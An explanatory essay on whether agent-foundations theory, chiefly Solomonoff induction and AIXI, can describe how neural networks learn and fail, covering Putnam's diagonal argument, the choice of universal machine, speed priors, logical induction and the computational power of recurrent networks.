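# Can agent-foundations theory describe how neural networks learn and fail?

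## What do agent-foundations frameworks say, and what would it take for them to describe a neural network?

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what reasoning and agency are, both for ideal reasoners and for reasoners with limited time and memory. It draws on probability theory, logic, decision theory and the theory of computation, mostly without reference to any particular AI architecture. The field developed within AI safety, where researchers hoped that a precise account of powerful reasoners would help people build one that does what its builders intend. Neural networks, the systems behind nearly all current AI, are large formulas with many adjustable numbers. Engineers tune these numbers through small, repeated corrections until the formula's outputs fit a body of data. Nobody derived today's networks from a theory of ideal reasoning, and researchers disagree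 about how far such a theory can describe what the networks learn and where they fail.

The name "agent foundations" is newer than most of the ideas it covers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, published a technical agenda in December 2014. According to an update on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the group gave the agenda a title beginning "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda that it planned to pursue in parallel. In the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that confidence in a safety-critical AI system requires understanding exactly what problem the system has to solve and exactly why that practical system should solve it. They set out to work on the problem statement immediately, but thought that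 explaining why a practical system should solve the problem would have to wait until such systems existed.

Agent foundations took computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build the full tree, but programmers use the concepts of trees and backtracking to explain why practical shortcuts work. Agent foundations looks for similar concepts for reasoning in general. The Alignment Forum's topic page *Agent foundations* lists questions such as how a mind can reason about a world too large to represent in full, how it can reason about itself, and what a goal is. Another, which bears directly on neural networks, is what sorts of agents we should expect a selection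 process such as evolution or network training to produce.

### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, is the framework that people most often compare with neural networks. In it, a predictor receives bits one at a time from an unknown source and, before each bit, gives a probability that it will be a 1. In Soares and Fallenstein's account, this set-up specifies three things that any theory of learning must: which worlds are possible (every one that a program can generate), how much credence each deserves at the start (more for simpler ones), and how to score the learner (by its predictions of the next observation).

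To make "every program" precise, fix a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program given unlimited time and memory. Let it take in a program bit by bit and write its output bit by bit, never erasing what it has written. Now feed it coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of 5 bits is 1/32, and in general a program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2 to the minus ℓ. Solomonoff's universal prior for a string x is the probability that a machine fed in this way will produce output beginning with x. In the notation of Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, it is

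M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The predicted probability that a 1 follows the string x is then M(x1)/M(x). This is the fraction of the total weight on programs that have printed x that belongs to those printing a 1 next.

Suppose, for example, that the data so far are 01010101 and that only two programs on the chosen machine matter. One is 5 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 9 bits long and alternates for eight bits, then prints zeros. Both fit the data perfectly, so their weights depend only on their lengths and are 1/32 and 1/512. Both print 0 as the ninth bit, but for the tenth the shorter program prints 1 and the longer one prints 0. The odds are therefore 16 to 1 that the tenth bit is 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent. Whichever program predicts that bit wrongly is ruled out, and the other then gets all the probability,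 even if it is the longer one. The example ignores the infinitely many other programs in the true sum, such as those that alternate for twenty bits and then stop.

This is a special case of a Bayesian mixture, a predictor that averages the predictions of many hypotheses, weighting each by how credible it is given the data so far. A program that prints one definite sequence is eliminated by its first wrong bit, whereas a hypothesis such as "a coin that lands heads three times in four" gains or loses weight gradually, in proportion to the probability it gave to each bit that occurred.

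Kolmogorov complexity, a related quantity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on the chosen machine. A million alternating bits have a very low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce them. Solomonoff's sum includes every program that fits, but short programs get so much more weight that the shortest usually contributes most of the total. Both quantities depend on the machine. The figures of 5 and 9 bits belong to one imagined machine, and a designer could build another that reversed their order. No computer can carry out the full sum, so any practical method can at best approximate it.

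AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, weights each by length as before, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the weighted mixture.

### Weights and small steps

The adjustable numbers in a neural network are its weights. With the weights fixed, the network is a function, for example from the sequence so far to a probability for the next symbol. Training needs a measure of how bad the outputs are, called the loss. For prediction, the usual choice is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A prediction of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a confident mistake gives a much larger loss. Average log loss is lowest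 when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. For example, if a source prints 1 three times in four, a predictor that always gives 1 a probability of 0.75 has an average loss of 0.81 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 1.67 bits for 0.99.

Gradient descent lowers the loss through many small changes to the weights. At each step, the training program computes how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, which gives the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) that the next bit will differ from the last one. At w = 0 this probability is one half. If the bits alternate, one gradient step (of size 1, with the loss in natural logarithms) raises w to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, and a second step raises them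 to about 0.88 and 0.71. Measured in base-2 logarithms, the loss per bit falls from 1 to 0.68 to 0.50, and further steps push it towards zero.

This procedure does not list rival programs or measure their length. It holds one setting of the weights at a time, and each step moves to a nearby setting. The little network could not represent "alternate for eight bits, then print zeros", because it has no way to count. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one explanation to another when both fit the data. This bias is explicit in the prior of Solomonoff induction, but in a network it comes from the form of the function, the starting weights and the path that training takes, and researchers have to work out afterwards what it is.

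Networks that predict sequences come in two main designs. A recurrent network carries forward an internal state, a list of numbers of fixed size, and updates it with each new symbol:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t).

Here x_t is the symbol at step t, h_t is the state after reading it, and f is a function that is determined by the weights and stays the same at every step. The prediction depends on h_t alone, so to use information from a thousand symbols ago, the network must preserve it through a thousand updates to a list of fixed length. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a widely used recurrent design with added components for holding information over many steps.

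A transformer, the design behind current large language models, keeps a list of numbers for every symbol in its context window rather than a running summary. The context window is the stretch of text it can process at once. In an operation called attention, the transformer scores the current and earlier positions for relevance at each position, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information at those positions. It stacks many layers of attention, with further processing in between, and computes its prediction from the top layer. It can access an old symbol within the window as easily as a recent one, but the memory it needs grows with the text, and it cannot access symbols outside the window.

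### Ideal, behaviour and mechanism

The claim that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

On the weakest reading, the theory is an ideal standard for measuring a network, as perfect play is for a chess program's moves. Proofs support this claim. For example, a mixture gives any sequence at least 2^(−5) times the probability that a 5-bit hypothesis in it gives, so its total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 5 bits. Such a guarantee is about the standard, so it holds however badly real networks perform and gives no information about them.

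The behaviour claim is that a network's outputs match those of the ideal predictor. It has to be tested by measurement, and it is incomplete until someone specifies the inputs, the hypotheses in the mixture and how large an error still counts as a match. Agreement on a single prediction is weak evidence. For example, the one-weight network with w at about 2.77 gives the tenth bit of the alternating sequence a probability of 16/17, as does the two-program mixture. But the mixture gives the ninth bit a probability of 1, because both programs print 0 there, and it does the same for later bits if the tenth is 1, whereas the network stays at 16/17 throughout.

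The mechanism claim is the stronger claim that the computation inside the network resembles the ideal one, with parts that stand for hypotheses, quantities that stand for their credibility, and steps that update them. A perfect match in behaviour would not establish this. For example, two devices could predict the flips of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally credible at the start. The first does the full Bayesian calculation. It stores a curve showing how credible each bias is, reshapes the curve after every flip, and averages over it to predict the next flip. After n flips with k heads, the resulting probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The second device stores only n and k and computes that fraction. After seven heads in ten flips, both devices give 8/12, and they agree on every other sequence too. No experiment that feeds in flips and records predictions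 can tell them apart, even though only the first device represents a range of hypotheses about the bias.

A defender of the mechanism claim could correctly reply that the counters do contain the curve in a sense, since anyone who knows n and k can redraw it. This makes the claim harder to test than it looks. Reading the ideal predictor's credences off a network's internal state shows that the information is present there, but not that the network reaches its predictions by weighing hypotheses. Testing that usually means altering the state and seeing what changes.

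The difference matters because devices that have behaved identically on every test so far can fail at different points, depending on their mechanism. A third device might be a table of 2,047 answers, one for every sequence of up to ten flips. It gives the same answers as the other two on those sequences but has no entry for an eleventh flip. Counters that can't go above 255 fail later, at flip 256.

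All three claims also need to specify what is learning and from what data. The learner could be the training process, in which case the hypotheses are the functions that different weights would compute, and the data are the training set. It could also be the trained network in use, whose weights no longer change. In that case, the hypotheses are the environments that might have produced the text or other sequence it is reading, and the data are the symbols it has read so far. This second kind of learning is called in-context learning. A network could resemble a Bayesian mixture in use even if its training process did not. The same distinctions apply to action in AIXI and other theories of agency, where the mechanism claim is that a trained network is a mesa-optimiser, a model that itself searches for actions that score well on an internal objective.

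Recent writing often moves between these claims. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, call Solomonoff induction a formal optimum for inference in the limit of infinite compute, and add that some evidence suggests frontier AI systems roughly approximate it. They support the first claim with a theorem that a rival can beat the right version of Solomonoff induction by a wide margin only if its code already holds extra information about the data. For the second, they survey findings about which functions networks tend to represent and how language models adapt to a text, and they call this evidence preliminary. They leave open whether the tendency extends to all short programs and what it implies for practical training methods. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, separates the normative question of whether designers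 should aim at this ideal from the descriptive question of whether it helps to describe machine learning as approaching it, and he is sceptical on both counts.

### When would such a description be useful?

Some people in the field would not accept that their theories have to pass tests on existing networks. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair (2025) describes his work as studying something in the real world almost exclusively through mathematics. He thinks agency does not depend on what an agent is made of. He wants to understand powerful agents, and he expects nothing useful from experiments on current models because, in his view, they do not display that phenomenon. He compares his work to the theory of computation, and doubts that experiments resolved any problems Alan Turing ran into while writing his 1936 paper.

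A long anonymous reply beneath the post objects that people and current models are both agent-like in some respects and not in others. The critic argues that which respects those are is a matter of fact, and that a theory that explains nothing about either gives us little reason to trust it when the first powerful systems arrive. The critic also suspects that computation is a rare case of an intuitive notion that could be formalised cleanly. Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of concepts that began in thought, including information theory and Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit. The critic replied that such ideas were accepted only after experiments had tested and corrected the early versions. Whoever is right, Altair's argument can defend only the claim that the theory is an ideal. The claim that it matches the behaviour or mechanism of existing networks has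 to be tested against what those networks do.

A description of this kind would be most useful to people concerned with safety when it covers failures. To pass a fair test of its usefulness, someone applying the theory must predict where a failure will occur, state the prediction in measurable quantities, and add something to what an ordinary machine-learning account already provides.

Committing in advance matters more here than in most sciences. Sterkenburg points out that for any prediction method a computer can run, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits on its running so that the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. It is enough to design the machine so that, within those limits, it emulates only that method. Suppose a network trained on alternating bits prints only zeros from position 257 on. A theorist can choose a machine on which "alternate for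 256 bits, then print zeros" is a shorter program than "alternate for ever", and say that the network favoured the simpler hypothesis. If the network had kept alternating, the theorist could have explained that just as well with a more familiar machine. To rule anything out, the theorist has to fix the machine, the set of hypotheses and the limits on computation before the network runs.

No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a tester has to choose a substitute, such as the size of the data after a particular program compresses it, and use it throughout. Log loss, sequence length, the amount of training data and the number of weights can be measured directly.

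The theory must add to machine learning's ordinary account of failure, which is already serviceable. On that account, networks do worse on inputs unlike their training data, when they have too few examples, and when they are too small for the task. Suppose engineers train a network on flips of two equally common kinds of coin, which land heads 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and then give it a coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time. The ordinary account implies that its predictions will get worse. If we model the network as a Bayesian mixture over the two training coins, we can be much more exact. After ten heads in a row, the odds are 59,049 to 1 (3 to the power of 10) in favour of the 75 per cent coin, so the network's prediction should stay just below 0.75 however many flips follow, with a steady excess loss of about 0.21 bits per flip. If the network had learned to count heads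 instead, its prediction would climb towards 0.95, so a short experiment could distinguish the two.

A sceptic may fairly reply that a mixture over two coins is textbook statistics and involves no universal machine. Evidence for Solomonoff's theory in particular would have to show that program length helps predict the network's performance. If two environments are equally rare in the training data and equally hard by the usual measures, the network would have to do worse on the one whose shortest description is longer, by roughly the amount that the difference in length implies.

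## Is Solomonoff induction a sound ideal for a real learner?

People who study ideal reasoners mostly do so to clear up confusion, without having to claim that any existing system resembles the ideal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defended this work in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world where people build rockets by trial and error but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. One character wants to know how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth. This problem is a simple stand-in for planning a rocket's course to the Moon, and people who cannot solve it lack the concepts for the harder task. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* uses the same comparison to distinguish such research from the engineering that gets a rocket off the ground and from the choice of a landing site. A later post, *an extended rocket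 alignment analogy*, grants that Newtonian mechanics would help a Moon mission but points out that many of the mission's other problems were at least as hard.

Richard Ngo doubted that intelligence has laws of that kind. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, he coined the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that reasoning is "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum in one short equation and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write an equation that derives an animal's fitness from its basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness. He has since moved close to the view he was criticising, but people still disagree about how much they can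 learn about limited systems by studying unlimited intelligence.

Newton's cannonball is useful because an engineer can start from the ideal orbit and then add air resistance and the Moon's pull as corrections of known size. To be useful in the same way, Solomonoff induction would have to define a single ideal, and moving closer to that ideal would have to measurably improve a real learner, but critics deny that it meets either condition.

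### Putnam's diagonal argument

The best-known objection is a year older than Solomonoff's theory. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought that a universal method should eventually detect any pattern a computer could generate, and that a computer should be able to carry the method out. He proved that no method can do both. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which works against any computable predictor:

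1. Run the predictor to find the probability it gives to the first bit being a 1.
2. If that probability is at most one half, make the first bit a 1. Otherwise, make it a 0. Either way, the predictor gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half.
3. Show the predictor this bit, run it again for the second bit, and continue in the same way for ever.

A program can generate the resulting sequence by running the predictor as a subroutine, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never converges on the right answers, and its log loss is at least 1 bit on every symbol. Another predictor that contains the program for this sequence has no loss, so the gap between the two is at least a million bits after a million symbols and keeps growing.

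For example, the coin-flip counter described earlier, with 1 standing for heads, gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This starts at 1/2, so the sequence that defeats the counter begins with 1. The probability of another 1 is then 2/3, so the second bit is 0. That returns the probability to 1/2, so the third bit is 1, and so on. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is about the simplest pattern there is. We could add the hypothesis "alternate, starting with 1" and give it half the weight, but the enlarged predictor is computable too, and 01 followed by 101010… defeats it. More computing power does not help either because, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, the rival that beats a given predictor needs only about as much time as the predictor itself.

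A mixture of all computable predictors would learn to predict any computable sequence, because one member of the mixture predicts that sequence perfectly. But Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, so no computer can run this mixture. A computer can't compile the list of predictors, because no program can separate all the programs that always give a prediction from those that sometimes run forever without giving one.

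### Levin's repair

Leonid Levin put Solomonoff's theory on a rigorous footing around 1970 by including programs that stall, so a computer can list all the programs without having to identify which ones stall. As a result, the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 may add up to less than one, with the remainder belonging to programs that print nothing more. A computer can also approximate the universal prior M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel and, whenever a program of length ℓ prints x, adds 2^(−ℓ) to a running total. The total rises towards M(x) and never exceeds it, although nobody can tell how far it still has to go. M dominates every other function that a computer can approximate in this way, meaning that it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other function gives it. So the universal method seems to belong to the class for which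 it is universal, which Putnam had ruled out for computable methods.

Sterkenburg objects that this is true of M but not of its predictions. A prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both the numerator and the denominator rise during the calculation. The ratio can therefore rise and fall repeatedly, so an unfinished calculation does not give even a lower bound on the answer.

He shows this with a second diagonal argument. If a computer could approach the predicted probabilities from below, we could use it to build a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. We write 1s until the calculation shows that the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence. We then write a 0, return to 1s until it happens again, and so on. The predictor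 gets every one of those 0s wrong, which contradicts the fact that it learns every computable sequence. So no computer can approach the probabilities from below. Weakening the standard of computability further does not help, since one of the two diagonal arguments works again at each new level.

Anyone using the method would have to decide when to stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the calculation and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's original argument applies to it. If no program can make the decision, a real learner can't use the method.

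Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He grants that M eventually learns every computable sequence, even though nobody can run it, but he sees no reason on that basis to prefer M to the plain mixture over all computable predictors, which is simpler and whose probabilities add up to one. His argument rules out a universal algorithm, but real learners might still usefully approach an ideal that none of them reaches.

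### The choice of machine

Anyone who holds the weaker hope has to specify which ideal they mean, because every universal machine gives its own version of M. The usual answer is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program, so a sequence's shortest programs on the two machines differ in length by at most a constant. If the translation takes 1,000 bits, one version's total log loss exceeds the other's by at most about 1,000 bits on any sequence. This difference is negligible over a billion symbols, but the bound guarantees nothing over the first 300, since a predictor that always assigns probability one half loses only 300 bits.

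The constant also has no upper limit across all pairs of machines. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines, their values for complexity per symbol converge as sequences get longer, but if we fix the sequence first, we can find two machines that disagree about its complexity by as much as we like.

A bad choice of universal machine can permanently harm an agent that acts. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) cites a result from Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's 2015 paper *Bad universal priors and notions of optimality* that any policy in any environment can be optimal on some universal machine. For example, a machine's shortest program by far might describe a world that gives a small reward for sitting still and no reward ever again after the first movement. An agent like AIXI that used this machine would sit still and never see the evidence that its belief was wrong.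 A pure predictor with a bad machine eventually recovers, because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts.

Defenders can also appeal to the long run, since two versions of Solomonoff induction almost surely come to agree on data from any computable random source. But Sterkenburg cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. The convergence result holds for the uncomputable versions, while two computable approximations need not agree even in the long run. So a defender who turns to approximations because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable can no longer rely on this result to answer the objection that different versions disagree.

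Young proposes a version of the theory that uses data to select the machine, partly because he thinks plain Solomonoff induction is a poor model of training. Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence, whereas a machine-learning system learns from a set of separate ones. Joining the set end to end can add information that it didn't contain, for example if someone has sorted the texts. Young puts a prior over universal machines and updates it on the whole dataset, which gives more weight to machines that assign the data a higher probability. The total excess loss, compared with the data's true source, is at most minus the logarithm of the source's initial weight, so the average excess shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. But Young also proves that mixing universal priors this way only produces another universal prior. The designer still has to choose the starting weights on the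 machines, and Young accepts that his theory depends on this choice just as the original depends on the choice of machine.

### Does simplicity do the work?

People often present Solomonoff induction as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg thinks this overstates the role of simplicity. Programs usually get their weights from fair coin flips, but he shows that a coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields the same family of universal predictors when we range over all suitable universal machines. Two programs of equal length can then have different weights. We can also get the whole family by mixing all of Levin's semi-computable hypotheses, using each computable set of positive weights. Whether one of these predictors "favours short programs" therefore depends on how we write it down.

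Any mixture that gives every hypothesis a positive weight has dominance, which means that its total loss is at most −log w more than that of any hypothesis with weight w. The bound requires only that w be positive. A mixture could penalise its thousand shortest programs by giving each a weight of only 2^(−50), and it would still lose at most 50 bits more than any of them on every sequence, however long. A mixture over infinitely many hypotheses must favour those near the top of some list, because positive weights with a finite total shrink towards zero. But this alone does not support Occam's razor, since the theory does not require the list to put simpler hypotheses first.

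Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff induction offers little guidance for machine learning. An engineer who wants to approximate the ideal has to choose a machine, and universal reliability justifies every machine equally. Any approximation that runs on a computer loses universal reliability, the ideal's one distinctive merit, and the theory offers no way to rank approximations by their short-run performance. He thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather designers accept that every learning method has a restrictive bias and work out which data suit it. He allows that the bias found in neural networks towards functions that compress well may be important, but he sees little use in calling it a proxy for the universal prior.

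### No Free Lunch and accessible information

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this criticism, including the point that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. But they think the alternative, choosing a suitable bias for each problem, can't explain why general-purpose learning works. They support this with a No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no learner does well across all possible problems.

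Their example uses functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return another number in the same range. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these values, and each of the 19 possible answers is given by 19^15 of them. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0. But the function that returns the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 fits the data just as well and gives 9.

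Under statistical learning theory, a learner should choose from a small class of functions, so that good performance on the training data reliably predicts performance on new data. The first function belongs to the class of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, which has 361 members. The second belongs to an equally small class, x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. The second class looks contrived to us, but the counting argument applies equally to both.

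Experience with earlier problems does not help either. Even if the learner has seen the whole function in each of a hundred earlier problems, every possible function for the next problem is still compatible with this record, in equally many ways. Evolution also needs an initial bias, which Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate with a toy population of creatures, each of which computes one function and survives a day only if it gives the right answer. If the initial population contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth, and about 1 in 19 of them survive.

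Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards what is accessible. They measure how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. For someone with no copy of *Hamlet*, that instruction is roughly as long as the whole play in compressed form, but someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command. A program with the same connection can reach any public software library with a few words, whereas no short command will fetch next year's share prices. They use the term "information vantage point" for everything a learner can already draw on, and represent it as an endless tape q that the universal machine U can read.

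Their ideal predictor is M^q, where M^q(x) is the probability that U prints something beginning with x when it can consult q and receives coin flips as its program. Write L for a predictor's total log loss and μ_p for a rival predictor with code p. The theorem states that for every p, q and x,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on U. The other term on the right is

MI^q(p : x) = log₂( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ),

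the number of bits that the ideal predictor would save on x if it could consult the rival's code as well as q. In words, a rival can beat M^q only by about as much as its code already contains about the data and q does not.

A universal machine can run any code on its tape, so a universal predictor with access to p gives x at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ_p gives it. Adding access to q lowers the predictor's probability for x by at most another fixed factor, because the machine can ignore q. The rival's lead over M^q is therefore at most the lead of a universal predictor with both p and q, plus a constant.

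For example, suppose that the code p contains the results of next year's 1,000 coin tosses. The rival predicts them without loss, while M^q loses about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows this because p holds about 1,000 bits of information about the tosses. Now suppose instead that p contains a million random bits unrelated to the data. An earlier bound, based on the complexity of the rival's code, would have allowed the rival a lead of about a million bits, but the new one allows almost none. A companion theorem limits attempts to create a better rival. A procedure that adds r bits of new code to what is already on q will produce a program with, on average, at most about r bits of extra information about the data, even if the procedure uses random numbers.

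This result depends heavily on how information is defined. The rival's information about the data is defined as the improvement that M^q would get from seeing the rival's code. The result is that this improvement is at least as large as the rival's lead, up to a constant that does not depend on the rival or the data. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative is substantially better than M^q, which does not imply that M^q predicts well.

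Ebtekar and colleagues address the problem of the reference machine by proposing that a learner use a machine with access to everything the learner has. If this store of information, q, is finite, they note, consulting it amounts to switching to another universal machine. The choice of machine then depends on the particular learner's situation instead of being arbitrary, although a constant that depends on U remains, and they suggest choosing U to make it small. Sterkenburg had already remarked that arguments for one machine over another look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias. That seems a fair description of q, but Ebtekar and colleagues could reply that this bias at least has a justification, since the learner could not have used information it didn't have.

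The theorem applies only to log loss, which rewards a predictor for hedging. If the predictor must commit to 0 or 1 and we count its mistakes, Putnam's argument again applies in full. There is a sequence on which the best guess of M^q is wrong every time, whereas either "always say 0" or "always say 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that such a sequence isn't natural, because constructing it requires the uncomputable values of M^q.

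Computing time is a bigger omission. M^q runs every program without a time limit, and the theorem compares only how well predictors use data. Ebtekar and colleagues remark in a footnote that with infinite computation to search for good predictors, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. Such a learner could work out anything that follows from what it already has, including mathematical results that nobody has reached yet. Real learners mostly lack the time to do this. Ebtekar and colleagues recognise the trade-off between time and data but leave it for others to analyse.

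### Learners that are part of their world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then both at MIRI, raised a different difficulty in *Embedded Agency*. AIXI stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. It receives observations, sends back actions, and can consider complete models of the environment. A real agent is part of its world and smaller than it, so it cannot hold an exact model of the whole.

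This undermines a common guarantee for Bayesian learning, that the learner's predictions approach the truth if the truth is among its hypotheses. No program can compute the predictions of Solomonoff induction, so a world in which events depend on those predictions is not among its hypotheses. Putnam's sequence comes from such a world, where a device reads each forecast and does the opposite. Learners that computers can run have a similar problem. If two equally fast learners each have one second to predict what the other will do, neither has time to simulate the other in full.

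A mixture may never settle on one hypothesis if the true one is missing. Suppose a learner uses the earlier mixture over two coins, which land heads 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and sees flips of a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 75 per cent coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 flips, the surplus of heads or tails is typically around 100, so the learner is almost certain of one of the coins, with odds of about 3^100 to 1. The surplus keeps wandering and will eventually change sign, and the learner then becomes just as certain of the other coin. Most of the time it loses about 1.21 bits per flip, whereas a predictor that always gave heads a probability of one half would lose 1.

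The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues partly answers this objection, because it holds for every sequence x and assumes nothing about where x came from. Even in a world that none of its programs describes, M^q predicts nearly as well as any accessible rival that reads the same data. The guarantee is weaker for agents, because their actions affect what they see next. A rival in the agent's place would have received different data, so comparing their losses on one shared sequence no longer shows which would have done better.

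### Ideals that count computing time

Speed priors change Solomonoff's weights so that slow programs count for less. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea in 2002. In one version, a program of length ℓ that takes t steps to print the data so far has weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit of length does. A computer can calculate these predictions as accurately as we like, because programs still running after T steps can add at most 1/T to the total weight.

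Putnam's argument applies to any computable predictor, so some computable sequence defeats this one too, but that sequence must be extremely slow to compute. The predictor loses at least n bits on the sequence's first n symbols. If a program of length ℓ prints those symbols in t steps, the predictor loses at most ℓ + log₂ t bits, so t is at least 2^(n−ℓ). For a 100-bit program, printing the first 300 symbols takes at least 2^200 steps, which no physical computer could carry out. A speed prior therefore gives up universality only on sequences that no real process could generate at any great length.

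The predictor is still far too slow to use. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar scheme that runs all programs in parallel and gives less time to longer ones. It performs comparably to any short, fast predictor, but the extra running time grows exponentially with that predictor's length.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, deals with uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could work out but hasn't yet, such as a distant digit of π. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and his colleagues found an algorithm that meets it. In this market, Putnam's trick becomes a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below one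 half. As the algorithm works through a series of such statements, its prices for them approach one half. It never learns which are true, but no trader can exploit its mistakes. These guarantees concern the long run, and the algorithm is much too slow for practical use.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Marc Finzi and colleagues, introduces epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with a given time limit can find in data. Epiplexity is the length of the program that, within the limit, gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. For example, a good pseudorandom number generator is a short program that turns a small seed into output that looks random. A million bits of its output have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the generator and the seed reproduce them. But a learner that can't break the generator within its time limit can do no better than give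 each bit a probability of one half of being 1. The program that best describes the bits within that limit is therefore tiny, and the learner can learn almost nothing from them. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest this work and Garrabrant's as starting points for a version of accessibility that takes computing time into account.

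## What can recurrent networks and transformers compute and learn, compared with a universal machine?

Solomonoff induction considers every program. A neural network can compute only the functions that some setting of its weights produces, so no amount of data can teach it any other function. Even when a suitable setting exists, training may not find it. Researchers study what an architecture can express mostly with proofs, and what it learns mostly with experiments. Both limits matter here because, as Grau-Moya and colleagues point out, any reasonable approximation to Solomonoff induction needs the full computing power of a Turing machine.

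### A tape inside a number

People often call neural networks Turing-complete, meaning that for every Turing machine, some network carries out the same computation. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved this for recurrent networks whose weights are rational numbers. The network's running time is proportional to the Turing machine's, and about 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal machine.

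A Turing machine has a fixed set of rules and an unlimited tape. The rules can go into the network's weights, but the state has a fixed number of units, so the tape has to go into the digits of the numbers those units hold. A tape is equivalent to two stacks, one for the symbols on each side of the machine's current position. (A stack is a pile in which only the top item is accessible.) Let a number g hold one stack, with g = 0 when it is empty. Pushing a bit w onto the stack changes g to

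g/4 + (2w + 1)/4.

Pushing a 0 onto an empty stack gives 0.25, and then pushing a 1 gives 0.8125. To read the top bit, a unit computes 4g − 2 and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Here the result is 1.25, which clips to 1. To remove that bit, the network computes 4g − 3, which gives 0.25, the value for a stack holding only the 0. Each operation is a weighted sum, clipped where necessary, so a unit of this network can compute it.

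Each push uses two more binary digits. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, estimate that a 32-bit number has room for only about 15 pushes. They also object that such proofs let the network read its whole input and then compute for as long as it needs, whereas networks in use normally read one symbol at a time and respond at once. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog computation via neural networks*, showed how much of the power comes from precision by allowing real-valued weights, which can have infinitely many digits. With such weights, a network limited to polynomial time can compute some functions that no Turing machine can, because a single weight can store an infinite table of answers that no program can generate.

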